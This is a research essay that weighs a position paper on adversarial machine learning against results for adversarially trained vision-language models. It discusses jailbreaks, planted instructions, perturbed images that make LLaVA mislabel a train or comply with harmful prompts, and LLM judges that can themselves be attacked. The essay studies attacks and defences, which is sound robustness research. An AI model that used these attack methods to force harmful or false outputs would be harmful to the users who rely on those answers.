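*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, a position paper (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025), argues that research on attacks has moved from a well-defined problem to several poorly defined ones. With a classifier, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255, and success means a wrong label. With a general-purpose language model, the attacker may write anything, and success may mean a "harmful" answer, which people judge differently. Text is made of discrete symbols, so gradients are less useful for finding attacks, and people still find more damaging inputs than automated methods do. Defences therefore lack both a precise goal and a reliable automated attack to train against. Evaluation is also harder, because researchers often rely on another language model to judge the results, which can be wrong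 or open to attack, and because companies update closed models without notice.

Their case studies include jailbreaks and planted instructions but not perturbed images, which are an intermediate case. The image is still a list of numbers, the perturbation has a fixed budget, and the attacker can use gradients, so the attacker's options are as clearly defined as before. What counts as a successful attack is less clear. With TeCoA, no attack at 4/255 made the model output the attacker's chosen message, but the model captioned one attacked picture of a yellow train as a yellow bus at a gas station. The user still got a wrong answer, even though the defence succeeded if we only count outputs that match the attacker's message.

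These results only partly support the claim that the new problems are harder to solve. Adversarial training also worked for vision-language models, and more data and computation improved it, as they had for classifiers. Against perturbations of 4/255, the Δ²LLaVA trained at 8/255 kept 88% of its clean accuracy on questions. Rando and colleagues also mention the opposing view that preventing one behaviour in every context may be easier than giving the right answer in every context. FARE's results support this view. At 4/255, the encoder blocked every dictated message, while accuracy on questions fell by more than half.

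A robust encoder helped less with goals such as refusing harmful requests, which are closer to what Rando and colleagues have in mind. Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA 40 harmful prompts together with a perturbed image. At a perturbation size of 64/255, the original model complied with 36 and the FARE version with 23. The FARE version complied with 13 even without a perturbation, and robustness to pixel changes can't prevent those failures. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

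The claim about evaluation has the strongest support. AutoAttack's ratio loss needs a list of class scores, which a model answering in text does not provide, so each group has to assemble its own test. Schlarmann's group and Wang, Xie and colleagues both tested LLaVA with the 4/255 FARE encoder, using the same kind of attack at the same budget. They got caption scores of 40.9 and 52.8 on different random samples of 500 pictures. That 12-point difference is four times DAFT's reported gain over FARE. The attack-free score that Wang and colleagues derived from input gradients is also least reliable for models that answer in text, where it agreed with attack-based rankings on only 73% of pairs, well below its overall average.
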